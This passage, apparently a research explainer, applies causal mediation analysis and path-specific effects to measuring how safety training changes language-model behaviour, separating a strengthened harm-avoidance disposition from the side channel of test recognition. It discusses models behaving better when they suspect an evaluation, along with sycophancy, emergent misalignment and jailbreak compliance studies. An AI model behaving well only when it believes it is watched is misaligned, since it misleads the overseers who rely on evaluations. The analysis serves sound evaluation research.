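# Path-specific effects: how much of a safety training change's impact on behaviour runs through one channel and not through a side effect

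## Direct effects, indirect effects and the channels between training and behaviour

A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's total effect on an outcome that travels along specified causal paths. The idea comes from mediation analysis, the branch of causal inference that studies how a cause produces its effect. Much of the field developed around medical and social questions, such as how much of a drug's benefit comes from the drug itself and how much from the patient's expectation of getting better. A similar question arises about language models, because a change in training can improve a model's behaviour for the reason its developers intended or for another reason.

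Suppose developers add a new round of safety training to a language model. They then test the old and new models on the same prompts, each of which gives the model a chance to do something misaligned, such as deleting a log that records its own mistake. The old model takes the misaligned action on 20% of the prompts and the new model on 8%. The developers meant to strengthen the model's disposition to avoid harm, but the training may also have taught it to recognise tests, and a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave worse elsewhere. How much of the 12-point drop came from the stronger disposition, and how much from test recognition?

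The training change is A, with A=1 for the new model and A=0 for the old one. The behaviour is Y, with Y=1 if the model takes the misaligned action on a prompt and Y=0 if it does not. The chosen mediator, M, is how strongly the disposition against harm operates on that prompt. The side-effect channel, Z, is the degree to which the model recognises the prompt as a test.

Causal inference draws such a story as a graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the one affects the other without passing through anything else in the graph. Here A has arrows to Z and to M, since the new round may change both. M has an arrow to Y. So does Z, because a model may hold back simply on suspecting a test. Z also has an arrow to M, because recognising a test may call up the disposition more strongly than an ordinary prompt would. There may be an arrow straight from A to Y as well, which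 stands for everything else the new round did, for instance making the model slower to take any action at all. The course notes *Types of path-specific causal mediation effects* use the same graph and list the four routes through it:

- A → M → Y: training strengthens the disposition, and the disposition prevents the misaligned action. This is the route the developers want to measure.
- A → Z → Y: training improves test recognition, and the model holds back because it suspects a test.
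- A → Z → M → Y: training improves test recognition, which calls up the disposition, which prevents the action.
- A → Y: training changes the behaviour in some way that involves neither variable.

An example with invented numbers shows why the list matters. Suppose M and Z are measured on scales from 0 to 1 and every arrow has a constant strength. The new round raises Z by 0.5 and directly raises M by 0.4. Each unit of Z adds 0.4 to M. Each unit of M lowers the rate of misaligned actions by 10 percentage points, as does each unit of Z, and the direct arrow from A to Y lowers it by 1 point. Multiplying along each route gives 4 points for A → M → Y, 5 for A → Z → Y, 2 for A → Z → M → Y and 1 for A → Y, or 12 in total. A developer could correctly report that half of the improvement went through the disposition, since 6 of the 12 points pass through M. But only 4 points, a third of the improvement,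 came by the intended route, A → M → Y. The other 2 points that pass through M depend on the model noticing that it faces a test.

### Potential outcomes and four effects

The strength of a real arrow is seldom constant, so the general definitions don't assume that it is. They use potential outcomes, which are the values a variable would take if someone set other variables to chosen values. Y(1) is the behaviour on a given prompt under the new training, and Y(0) is the behaviour under the old. M(1) and M(0) are the strengths of the disposition under the new and old training. Y(a, m) is the behaviour if someone sets the training to a and the disposition to m. E is the average over prompts.

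| Effect | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(1) − Y(0)] | The difference in average behaviour with and without the training change, by all routes together. |
| Controlled direct effect | E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)] | The effect of the training change when someone fixes the disposition at one value m on every prompt. |
| Natural direct effect | E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] | The effect the training change would have if the disposition stayed, prompt by prompt, where it was in the old model. |
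| Natural indirect effect | E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] | The effect of giving the old model, prompt by prompt, the disposition it would have had after the new training, with all else as it was. |

The natural direct effect can be zero even when the controlled direct effect is not. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, imagines a drug that causes headaches, so patients who take it also take aspirin. Suppose one patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for this patient only with aspirin. The patient's natural direct effect is zero, because it holds aspirin at the level the patient would choose without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at some positive dose is not zero. Pearl calls the controlled effect prescriptive because it describes what would happen under an imposed dose, and he calls the natural effect descriptive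 because it is based on what each patient would do anyway.

The controlled direct effect has no controlled indirect counterpart. Holding M constant blocks every path through M, but no variable can be held constant to block the direct arrow and leave the other paths open. For the same reason, a controlled direct effect cannot by itself show that any mediation took place. Didelez and Andrews (2019), in *Assessing In/Direct Effects*, point out that the effect could have the same value even if M came before A or the two were unrelated.

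Natural effects get around this with a nested counterfactual, an outcome such as Y(1, M(0)) in which the training takes one setting and the mediator takes the value it would have had under the other. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) introduced the idea, using the word "pure" where Pearl later used "natural". The paper showed that adjusting for the mediator, then the most common way to estimate a direct effect, can give a biased answer. It also showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each subject receives both exposures in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

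That second finding also matters for language models. Developers who keep both checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights) can run every prompt through each, which gives them a nearly ideal crossover trial. If they can also measure the disposition, they have Y(0), Y(1), M(0) and M(1) for every prompt, whereas a medical researcher usually has half of these for each patient. The developers still do not have Y(1, M(0)), because neither checkpoint, run without modification, combines the new training with the old disposition.

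According to Pearl's review, *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (2014), the 1992 result led researchers to abandon natural effects for nine years because they thought these effects had no empirical content. His 2001 paper revived them by giving conditions under which data determine them and arguing that they answer practical questions.

### Why multiplying coefficients fails

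Researchers measured mediation with a pair of regressions long before these definitions, and very often still do. They estimate how much the cause changes the mediator, then how much the mediator changes the outcome with the cause held fixed, and multiply the two coefficients. An influential 1986 paper by Baron and Kenny spread the method through the social sciences. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2019) found that less than 4% of articles with a mediation analysis in top psychology and psychiatry journals from 2013 to 2018 used the causal approach.

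When the effect along each arrow is constant, multiplying the effects along a path gives the correct indirect effect. In the invented numbers above, the new round raises M by 0.6 in total and each unit of M adds 10 points, so 6 points pass through M. The product can be wrong when M's effect depends on A.

Pearl's 2014 review works through an example with three binary variables: whether a student enters a training programme (A), spends more than three hours a week on homework (M), and passes an exam (Y). A trial assigns students to the programme at random, and nothing confounds the effect of homework on exam results.

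| | Pass rate without much homework | Pass rate with much homework | Share doing much homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the programme | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| With the programme | 40% | 80% | 75% |

The programme raises the share of students doing much homework by 35 percentage points. Doing much homework adds 10 points for a student outside the programme and 40 for a student in it, so the indirect effect is 3.5 points using the first value and 14 using the second. A regression that ignores this interaction blends the two values. If the groups are of equal size, the blended coefficient is about 23 points, and multiplying it by 0.35 gives about 8 points, which matches neither indirect effect. That result would also change if the investigator enrolled more students in one group than the other, even if nothing about homework or the programme had changed.

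Under the potential-outcome definitions, the total effect is 46 points, because the overall pass rate is 24% without the programme and 70% with it. The natural direct effect is the programme's effect when homework stays at its old distribution. The programme then adds 50 points for 40% of students and 20 points for the other 60%, an average of 32 points. The natural indirect effect is the effect of raising homework as much as the programme would while leaving everyone out of the programme. This is 0.35 times 10 points, or 3.5 points. The direct and indirect effects add up to 35.5 points, less than the total effect of 46.

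The missing 10.5 points have a plain algebraic source, which Didelez and Andrews set out. Leaving covariates aside, write the mediator as M = β₀ + β₁A plus noise, and the outcome as Y = θ₀ + θ₁A + θ₂M + θ₃AM plus noise. Substituting the one equation into the other gives

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = constant + (θ₁ + θ₃β₀)a + θ₂β₁a′ + θ₃β₁aa′.

The expression contains the familiar product θ₂β₁, which equals the natural indirect effect, and a term in aa′, which appears only when the cause acts both directly and through the mediator. In the homework example, θ₃ is 0.30 and β₁ is 0.35, and their product is the missing 0.105. This product is zero if the mediator's effect does not depend on A, because θ₃ is then zero.

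Those points can be counted in either the indirect or the direct effect. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, describe both ways to make the parts add up to the total. The first adds the natural direct effect of 32 to an indirect effect that includes the points, E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))], which is 14. The second adds the indirect effect of 3.5 to a direct effect that includes them, E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1))], which is 42.5. Robins and Greenland called the version of an effect that excludes the interplay "pure" and the version that includes it "total". Later usage varies. Pearl's natural indirect effect is the pure one, but Steen and Vansteelandt use the same name for the total one, so a reader has to check the formula.

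Pearl reads the 14 points, 30% of the total, as the part of the improvement that is owed to mediation, because it would disappear if homework could not respond to the programme. The 3.5 points, under 8%, are the part that extra homework explains by itself. The developers can likewise ask how much of the drop would vanish if the new round had left the disposition unchanged, or how much of it the stronger disposition would have produced in the old model. Either answer could be described as "how much came from the disposition". Their case could easily involve an interaction too. If the new round also taught the model to foresee the harm in an action, a given strength of disposition would prevent more harm in the new model than in the old, since a disposition against harm can only stop harms that the model foresees. The two answers would then differ, and a single percentage reported without its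 formula would be close to meaningless.

The product can also be wrong for reasons other than interaction. Nguyen and colleagues list further conditions that it generally needs, including that the analysis has dealt with all confounding, and that either the effect of A on M or the effect of M on Y is the same for every individual, or the two effects vary independently of each other. The last condition would fail if, for example, training strengthened the disposition only on blatant prompts, where the old model already behaved well, while a stronger disposition would change behaviour only on subtle prompts. Both average effects could then be substantial, and so could their product, even though training did not improve behaviour through the disposition on any prompt.

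### Effects along chosen arrows

Even a correctly computed natural indirect effect is not quite what the developers want, because it includes every route through M. It would count the 2 points that reached the disposition through test recognition. To exclude them, the developers have to specify which arrows in the causal graph to include, as well as the mediator.

Pearl's 2001 paper already gives the general definition. The analyst selects the arrows that the effect may use. Every other arrow passes to the variable at its head the value that the variable at its tail would have had under A=0. The path-specific effect is the total effect of A in this modified model. Only the inputs along the blocked arrows are held constant, which is why Pearl describes the operation as deactivating paths rather than fixing variables. He left open which of these effects can be determined from data. *Identifiability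 of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) addresses that question, using the AIDS drug AZT as an example. AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. To study how antibiotics and AZT together affect survival, one might ask how AZT would affect survival if doctors gave antibiotics as they would have without AZT, while all its other consequences still occurred. This effect, which runs along every arrow except the one from antibiotics to survival, is neither a direct nor an indirect effect of AZT.

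For the developers' route the recipe gives

E[Y(0, Z(0), M(1, Z(0))) − Y(0)].

Z(0) is the level of test recognition in the old model, and M(1, Z(0)) is the disposition that the new training would produce alongside that level of recognition. The effect is the difference in behaviour between the old model and a model that has this disposition but is otherwise the same as the old one. Steen and Vansteelandt use the same expression for a trial of job-search workshops, in which 1,249 unemployed people were invited to the workshops and 552 received a booklet of tips. The outcome is depressive symptoms, the mediator is finding work, and the variable to exclude is the participants' confidence in their own abilities. The workshops may raise this confidence, which may both help people find work and improve their mood directly.

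Written out in the same way, the natural indirect effect has M(1, Z(1)) in place of M(1, Z(0)). With the invented numbers, the developers' expression gives a drop of 4 points and the natural indirect effect a drop of 6. The developers' expression keeps test recognition, Z, at its old value throughout, whereas the natural indirect effect uses the old value on the route Z → Y and the new value on the route Z → M. A variable that has to take both values in this way is called a recanting witness, and it is an obstacle to estimating the effect from data.

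### The naturalness objection

All of these definitions except the total and controlled effects require setting a mediator to the value it would have had in circumstances that did not occur. Critics object that nobody can do this. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, give the example of hormone replacement therapy. Women on the therapy see doctors more often and so have more mammograms, and some of their excess of breast cancer is due to extra detection. A natural indirect effect seems suited to measuring that part of the excess, but it supposes that each woman off the therapy has exactly the screening she would have had on it. A health service cannot arrange this, because it can only offer mammograms to some definable group of women. Naimi and colleagues conclude that natural effects can never guide a policy and that epidemiologists would often do better to estimate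 controlled direct effects. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2006), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, take the milder position that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if an analyst makes clear how someone could carry out the intervention in practice.

The usual answer is that a natural effect describes a mechanism rather than a policy. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish an explanatory purpose, accounting for a total effect that has already occurred, from an interventional one, predicting the result of some action. On this view the developers are asking why a number fell, and it does not matter that no one could administer M(0) as a treatment. Naimi and colleagues are not persuaded, because they doubt that an analysis with no clear bearing on action is of much use to epidemiology. That part of their case depends on the purposes of public health, so it has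 less force for people who want to understand a model they have built.

A harder problem for the mechanism reply is that the claimed mechanism may be impossible to check. In *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, Robins and Richardson (2010) construct a process for which Pearl's standard model gives the wrong natural direct effect but correctly predicts the result of every experiment on the cause, the mediator and the outcome, so no such experiment could reveal the error.

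Pearl also replies that natural effects do carry policy content, though of an unusual sort. If a manufacturer reformulates the drug so that it no longer causes headaches, patients still take aspirin for their other headaches, so their intake isn't fixed, and the natural direct effect predicts how well the new pill will work. Naimi and colleagues object that specifying how to disable an arrow adds a new variable to the graph, which turns the natural effect into a controlled effect of that variable. Robins and Richardson agree about the new variable but treat it as a reconciliation, because an experiment can test the natural effect in the larger graph. They add that specifying the intervention sometimes yields a practical one and sometimes shows that it is far-fetched. Placebo trials are a familiar success, since patients on placebo have the same expectations as treated patients but don't receive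 the active ingredient.

Naimi and colleagues call it impossible to set a mediator to its counterfactual value for a woman and her mammograms. That premise is much weaker for language models, where researchers can at least attempt the operation by recording an internal activation in one run and writing it into another. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) states the natural direct and indirect effects for generative models with an internal activation as the mediator. The cause there is a change to the prompt, not to the training, and a recorded activation may not be the disposition that the developers have in mind.

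Given this objection, the developers still have to choose which effect to estimate. If they want to know whether the new round worked as designed, and so whether to build the next one the same way, they need the effect along A → M → Y. If they must decide whether to release the model, they may care more about a controlled direct effect with Z held fixed, E[Y(1, z) − Y(0, z)], where z is the level at which the model does not take a prompt for a test at all. With the invented numbers, that effect is a drop of 5 points, of which 4 came through the disposition and 1 through neither channel.

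## What counts as the effect of a training change

Every effect defined so far compares A=1 with A=0, so its meaning depends on what differs between the two. Epidemiologists call the cause under study the exposure and whatever receives it, such as a patient, the unit. With language models, people use "the effect of training" for at least three comparisons, which differ in both exposure and unit.

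| Comparison | Exposure | Unit | What is mixed in with the safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One released model against the next | Replacing the old model with the new one | A prompt | Changes in base model, data, compute and every other stage of training, plus chance differences between runs |
| Two checkpoints of one run | All the training between the two checkpoints | A prompt | Anything else the developers did in that interval |
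| A re-run with one component changed | The component | A training run | Chance differences between runs |

Comparing releases is easy because it requires only the finished models. Anthropic reports in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 that the model improved on Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures, but showed some concerning hints about evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. The developers in the running example also see better behaviour, along with a side-effect channel that may have changed. Comparing two checkpoints of one run rules out some explanations for a difference in behaviour, because both checkpoints share a pretraining run and all the training up to the earlier one.

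Re-running training with one component changed comes closest to isolating that component's effect. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used such re-runs to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same settings and random seed (the number that fixes chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples), so the comparison measures the effect of the answers' content. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst attainable behaviour, the models' average shifts ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, while the controls stayed near zero.

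### Swapping models and crediting ingredients

An evaluator who runs each prompt through both models sees both outcomes, as in the crossover trial described earlier. Models usually sample their answers at random, so the outcome on a prompt is a rate, and estimating it takes several answers. Nothing confounds the comparison, because the evaluator decides which model answers and uses the same prompt for both. The developers' drop from 20% to 8% is therefore the causal effect, on these prompts, of replacing the old model with the new one.

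Crediting the drop to the safety round is a different claim. Write T(a, b, s) for the model that results from safety round a, all other ingredients b and chance s, and write Y[T] for its rate of misaligned actions. The observed difference then splits into two parts:

Y[T(1, b₁, s₁)] − Y[T(0, b₀, s₀)] = {Y[T(1, b₁, s₁)] − Y[T(0, b₁, s₁)]} + {Y[T(0, b₁, s₁)] − Y[T(0, b₀, s₀)]}.

The part in the first braces is the effect of the safety round, given the new model's other ingredients. The rest is the effect of everything else that changed. Both parts contain T(0, b₁, s₁), the new model without its safety round, which nobody trained. If that model would have taken the misaligned action on 13% of prompts, the safety round removed 5 points and the other changes removed 7. If it would have done so on 20%, the safety round removed all 12. Running more prompts through the two existing models can't show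 which is true. Comparing those models is therefore an experiment, but attributing the difference to one ingredient is an observational claim, and it needs the same kind of assumptions as observational claims in medicine.

### Bundled changes and confounding by indication

Developers rarely change one thing at a time. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it markedly sycophantic, then withdrew it. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. If that is right, no change has a single effect, because the effect of each depends on which others are present. A factorial design, which trains models on different combinations of the changes, could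 show this. OpenAI's usual A/B tests give a small number of users the new model and compare whole models, so they can't show how the changes interact.

The side-effect channel, test recognition, can also change because of training unrelated to safety. OpenAI found that in o3 and newer models, reasoning about the model's own situation increased during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. Suppose the developers' new model had both a new safety round and more of this reinforcement learning. All of its increase in test recognition might then come from the reinforcement learning. In that case, the route A → Z would exist if A is the whole update, but not if A is the safety round alone. The graph in the previous section is therefore incomplete without a definition of A.

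Developers don't choose training ingredients at random, but add safety training where earlier models failed. After GPT-4o proved sycophantic, for example, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was refining its core training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. Someone who later compared many models might find the most anti-sycophancy training where sycophancy had been worst, and conclude that such training does little or even does harm. Epidemiologists call this problem confounding by indication. Doctors prescribe blood-pressure drugs to people with high blood pressure, so people who take the drugs may have higher blood pressure than people who don't, even when the drugs work.

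A comparison with the model's own predecessor can have the opposite bias. If developers react to an unusually bad score, and part of that score was bad luck, the next model will tend to score better whatever they do. The size of this improvement depends on how much luck affects a training run.

### Why more prompts do not replace a second run

When the claim is about an ingredient or a method, the unit is a training run, and two released models supply one run for each setting of A. A thousand prompts give a thousand measurements of the same two runs. Let σ²(run) be the variance in the rate of misaligned actions between runs that differ only by chance, and σ²(answer) the variance between answers within a run. For a fixed kind of prompt, and treating the answers as independent, an average over R runs with n answers each has variance

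σ²(run)/R + σ²(answer)/(Rn).

More prompts shrink only the second term.

The first term can be large. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained three one-billion-parameter models on each of 25 datasets, varying only the seed. They gave each model the same safety training under two further seeds, producing 150 models, and had each of these answer 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times. A single model's average non-refusal rate estimated the average for its dataset with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. Random sampling of the answers can explain at most about 0.2 points of that, because each model gave more than 64,000 answers. Using three pretraining runs per dataset cut the error to 1.99 points. When two datasets were compared using one model from each, 23.4% of comparisons ranked them in the opposite order from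 their six-model averages.

Suppose the developers tested both models on 1,000 prompts, and the models came from separate pretraining runs with the same 3.44-point error. The standard error of the 12-point drop is about 1.5 points if it includes only variation between prompts, and about 5 if it also includes variation between runs. With the larger error, the total drop would still be distinguishable from noise, but the 4 points that came through A → M → Y would not.

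Safety outcomes also vary when only fine-tuning is repeated. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two harmless instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes through the data complied with 73% to 82% of 440 unsafe requests, depending on the seed, though random sampling of the answers may account for part of that range. Every combination produced a model substantially more harmful than the starting one, so the seed here affected the size of the effect but not whether there was one.

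Other effects are less certain. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained five models with five seeds each and, for one method, found that sycophancy rose by 4.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 12.0. That spread includes differences between models as well as between seeds. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein in which emergent misalignment appeared consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. Seed noise also varies too much for an evaluator to apply one figure to every result. On standard language-understanding tasks, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found variances in accuracy across five seeds that correspond to standard deviations from about 0.3 to 4.3 points.

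Domingues and colleagues gave both arms of a comparison the same seed, but this does not remove random variation between training runs. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. Per-prompt compliance rates correlated at 0.844 across the three runs, not much above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds. Small numerical differences in GPU computation were enough to produce a different model. The problem is probably milder in fine-tuning, since two models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the seed of their safety training correlated at 0.984. But Domingues and colleagues trained only one model per combination, and they note that their confidence intervals leave out variation between training runs.

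The same results give a rough estimate of how much luck contributes to confounding by indication. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in average non-refusal to the dataset, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the seed of the safety training. Suppose a model from this population complies 10 points more often than average, and its developers respond with a change to the safety training that does nothing. If the next model comes from a new pretraining run on the same data, only the dataset's contribution carries over and the expected excess falls to about 5 points, so the useless change appears to have halved the problem. If the developers keep the pretrained model and redo only the safety training, the apparent improvement is about 2 points.

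Runs also differ in *which* prompts cause trouble, and this matters for an analysis of channels. Averaged over the 25 datasets, per-prompt rates correlated at 0.811 between pretraining runs on the same data, hardly more than the 0.779 between runs on different data. The developers can measure M(0) and M(1) on every prompt, but if they trained the model again, their disposition measure might rise on different prompts. Measurements of a model's internals may be at least as fragile. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites work by Szablewski and colleagues in which interpretability results depended strongly and unpredictably on the recipe used to deliberately train a known flaw into models.

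### Designs that come closer to one ingredient

The most direct remedy is to repeat the training many times and choose at random which runs include the safety round. Randomisation breaks the link between the safety round and earlier failures, and repetition averages out chance differences between runs. This takes a lot of compute. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 3.44 points, detecting a 4-point effect with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about twelve runs in each group. Chang and colleagues cite pretraining runs at seven billion parameters that took about 15,000 GPU-hours each. Repeating only a fine-tuning stage takes far less compute, but the result then applies to only one pretrained model.

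Researchers therefore tend to vary pretraining only in small models. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained four small models that differed only in the share of one type of pretraining data, which ranged from 32.5% to 100%. On a hard synthetic task, the spread of misalignment, measured relative to misalignment on the trained task, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share increased. On an easy task, the share made little difference. Each setting had one model, so the sample size is four. The paper calls full sweeps of this sort infeasible at the scale of real language models and leaves open whether the pattern holds at that scale.

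Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, faced the same retraining problem when they defined a path-specific effect of training data. They trained a model on programs that move a robot around a grid and asked whether it had learned to represent the intermediate states of the grid, which never appeared in its training text. They tested this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off a model's internal state. A probe may succeed because of what the model learned or because of what the probe learned from its own labelled examples, and they wanted to isolate the effect that runs through the model. Computing that effect directly would mean retraining the model on data generated by different rules while leaving the probe's data unchanged, which they judge would take too much compute for large models. They proved instead that, if the alternative rules meet two conditions,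 training and testing the probe a second time is enough to show that the effect is above zero. This method does not measure the size of the effect, so the developers could not use it to work out what share of the drop came by the intended route.

Some designs avoid retraining altogether by exploiting random variation inside a single run. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used the shuffled order in which a model sees its training data. They wanted to know how much training on a passage improves the model's ability to predict that passage. The unit is a passage, and the exposure is training on it at step g. Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in the score of the trained passages and subtracts the change over the same period for passages held out of training:

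[Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_{g−1}(g)] − [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞)].

Here Ȳ_c(g) is the average score, at checkpoint c, of passages that the model trained on at step g, and ∞ marks the held-out passages. The method assumes that the two groups' scores would have followed parallel trends if the model had not trained on the first group, and that training on a passage has no effect before it happens. Lesci and colleagues applied it to the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and followed 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones across 96 checkpoints. They found that larger models memorised passages more strongly and for longer.

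One run is enough in this design because it contains thousands of units that receive the exposure at different times. A safety round has no comparable unexposed units, because developers intend it to change behaviour even on prompts the model has never seen. An evaluator therefore can't use held-out prompts to estimate how the model would have behaved without the round. Subtracting the change on those prompts would remove the effect the evaluator wants to measure.

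Lesci and colleagues also separate the effect of training on one specific model from the effect averaged over possible training runs, and the developers face the same choice. They need the effect on the new model, including any part due to chance in its training run, to decide whether to release it, but they need the average to decide whether to use the same safety round next year.

Another approach compares models that were trained differently and tries to cancel one known difference. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At equal pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers suspected that developers had begun to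 train on material resembling the tests, so they fine-tuned every model on the same task data, around 100,000 multiple-choice examples or 600,000 mathematics examples. The gap between old and new models then became small and statistically insignificant.

The researchers then tested the method on a gap they had created themselves. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data, and the copies outperformed the originals by about as much as the newer models had. Fine-tuning both groups further removed the gap. This makes the explanation much more convincing than the first result alone, because the researchers knew what had caused this gap.

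The adjustment resembles a controlled direct effect because it brings a side-effect channel, familiarity with the task, to about the same high level in every model and compares what remains. But it needs plenty of suitable data. A later paper, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), found the fine-tuning highly sensitive to the evaluator's choice of data and proposes a round of reinforcement learning instead. Applying the adjustment to safety would also be risky. Fraser and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning made models much more willing to comply with unsafe requests, so fine-tuning both of the developers' models to equalise their test recognition might damage the disposition as well. It would also equalise recognition at a high level, whereas a release decision requires comparing the models at the level where they do not take a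 prompt for a test.

Open checkpoint series make the bundle of changes smaller. The developers of the open model family Olmo 3 published checkpoints taken after pretraining and after each of several later stages. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) ran the same 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark through these checkpoints, three times each, and had another model judge whether the answers showed any awareness of being tested. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with at least a weak sign of awareness was 0.9% after pretraining, 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate example answers), 3.8% after training on preferences between answers, and 6.1% in the final reasoning model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.5% to 3.7% at supervised fine-tuning and did not rise further.

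Probes of the internal signal showed a similar pattern. They already distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in the pretrained models, and their accuracy improved after supervised fine-tuning and changed little afterwards. Much of the change in Z therefore seems to come from supervised fine-tuning. That stage is a narrower exposure than a whole release, but it also teaches a model to behave as an assistant in general, and the series contains only one run at each size. The late rise in the larger model is also ambiguous, because a reasoning model writes out its thoughts and so may simply have more occasions to mention a test.

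### What randomising the training change leaves open

Suppose the developers could run the ideal experiment, with dozens of training runs and a coin toss before each to determine whether it includes the safety round, A. The difference in average behaviour, Y, between the two groups would then identify the round's total effect. Comparing the groups would also identify the round's effect on the disposition, M, and on test recognition, Z. It would not identify the effect of M on Y, because only A was randomised.

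The invented numbers from the previous section, in which a unit of M or of Z lowers the rate of misaligned actions by 10 points and a unit of Z adds 0.4 to M, show how much this can matter. To estimate the effect of M, the developers regress behaviour on the disposition across prompts, separately within each group of runs. On prompts that the model recognises as tests, the disposition is stronger, but the model also holds back simply because it suspects a test. The regression lumps the two together, and its slope is

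10 + 10 × Cov(Z, M)/Var(M).

If test recognition accounts for 40% of the variance in M across prompts, the ratio in this formula is exactly 1 and the slope is 20 points, twice the true effect. The safety round raises M by 0.6 in total, so the developers would attribute 0.6 × 20 = 12 points, the entire drop, to the disposition. In fact, only 6 points pass through the disposition, and only 4 arrive by the intended route. Adding more randomised runs would reduce the uncertainty in the estimate but would not correct the error.

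In this example, the developers could recover the right slope by measuring Z and including it in the regression, because every arrow has a constant strength and nothing else affects both M and Y. Real prompts also differ in how blatant the harm is, and more blatant harm may both strengthen the disposition and independently make the model hold back. The developers can adjust for blatancy because it is a fixed property of the prompt. Test recognition is harder to adjust for because the safety round changes it, so each prompt has one value of Z under the old training and another under the new.

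## When the effect through one channel can be identified

Test recognition, Z, is an exposure-induced confounder, meaning a confounder that the training change alters. Adjusting for it blocks A → Z → M → Y, one of the two routes that make up the whole effect through the disposition, M. The developers want only the effect along A → M → Y, and adjustment can work for that route.

An effect is identified if it can be computed from the distribution of observable variables under stated assumptions. Whether a path-specific effect is identified depends mostly on the shape of the causal graph.

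### The recanting witness criterion

Avin and colleagues proved a graphical test for whether experiments can determine the effect through one channel. An arrow is blocked if the effect may not pass through it. A variable other than A is a recanting witness if a path of unblocked arrows leads to it from A, and it has both a path to Y with no blocked arrows and a path to Y with at least one. If the graph has a recanting witness, even unlimited experiments that apply one setting of A at a time cannot determine the effect. Such experiments can determine it if the graph has no recanting witness and no hidden variable affects two of the variables in the graph.

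The same proof gives a shortcut, because it shows that every identifiable effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving A. Each of those arrows therefore has to carry a single value, old or new. In the developers' graph, three arrows leave A, and two of the four routes start with the same arrow.

| Effect | Arrows leaving A | Identified? |
|---|---|---|
| A → M → Y | A → M, which no other route uses | Yes |
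| A → Y | A → Y, which no other route uses | Yes |
| A → Z → Y | A → Z, shared with A → Z → M → Y | No |
| A → Z → M → Y | A → Z, shared with A → Z → Y | No |
| Both routes through Z together | A → Z, with nothing left out | Yes |
| Both routes through M together | A → M, and A → Z for one of its two routes | No |

*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result by moving from Y(1) to Y(0) one route at a time. Of the five nested counterfactuals along the way, only Y(0, Z(0), M(1, Z(1))) is not identified, because its average depends on the joint distribution of Z(0) and Z(1) across prompts. An experiment that runs each prompt through only one of the two models shows how often each model recognises a test, but not whether they recognise the same tests. Interventional and recanting-twin effects avoid this problem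 by replacing some of these values with random draws, but this changes the quantity being estimated.

Recent papers use the term "recanting witness" more loosely than its 2005 definition allows. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) and *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) apply it to any exposure-induced confounder of the mediator and the outcome. Both study the route A → M → Y and call Z a recanting witness, though under the 2005 definition Z is one for the whole effect through M but not for that route. So when a recent paper uses the term, the effect it studies may still be identifiable.

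### If the disposition affects test recognition

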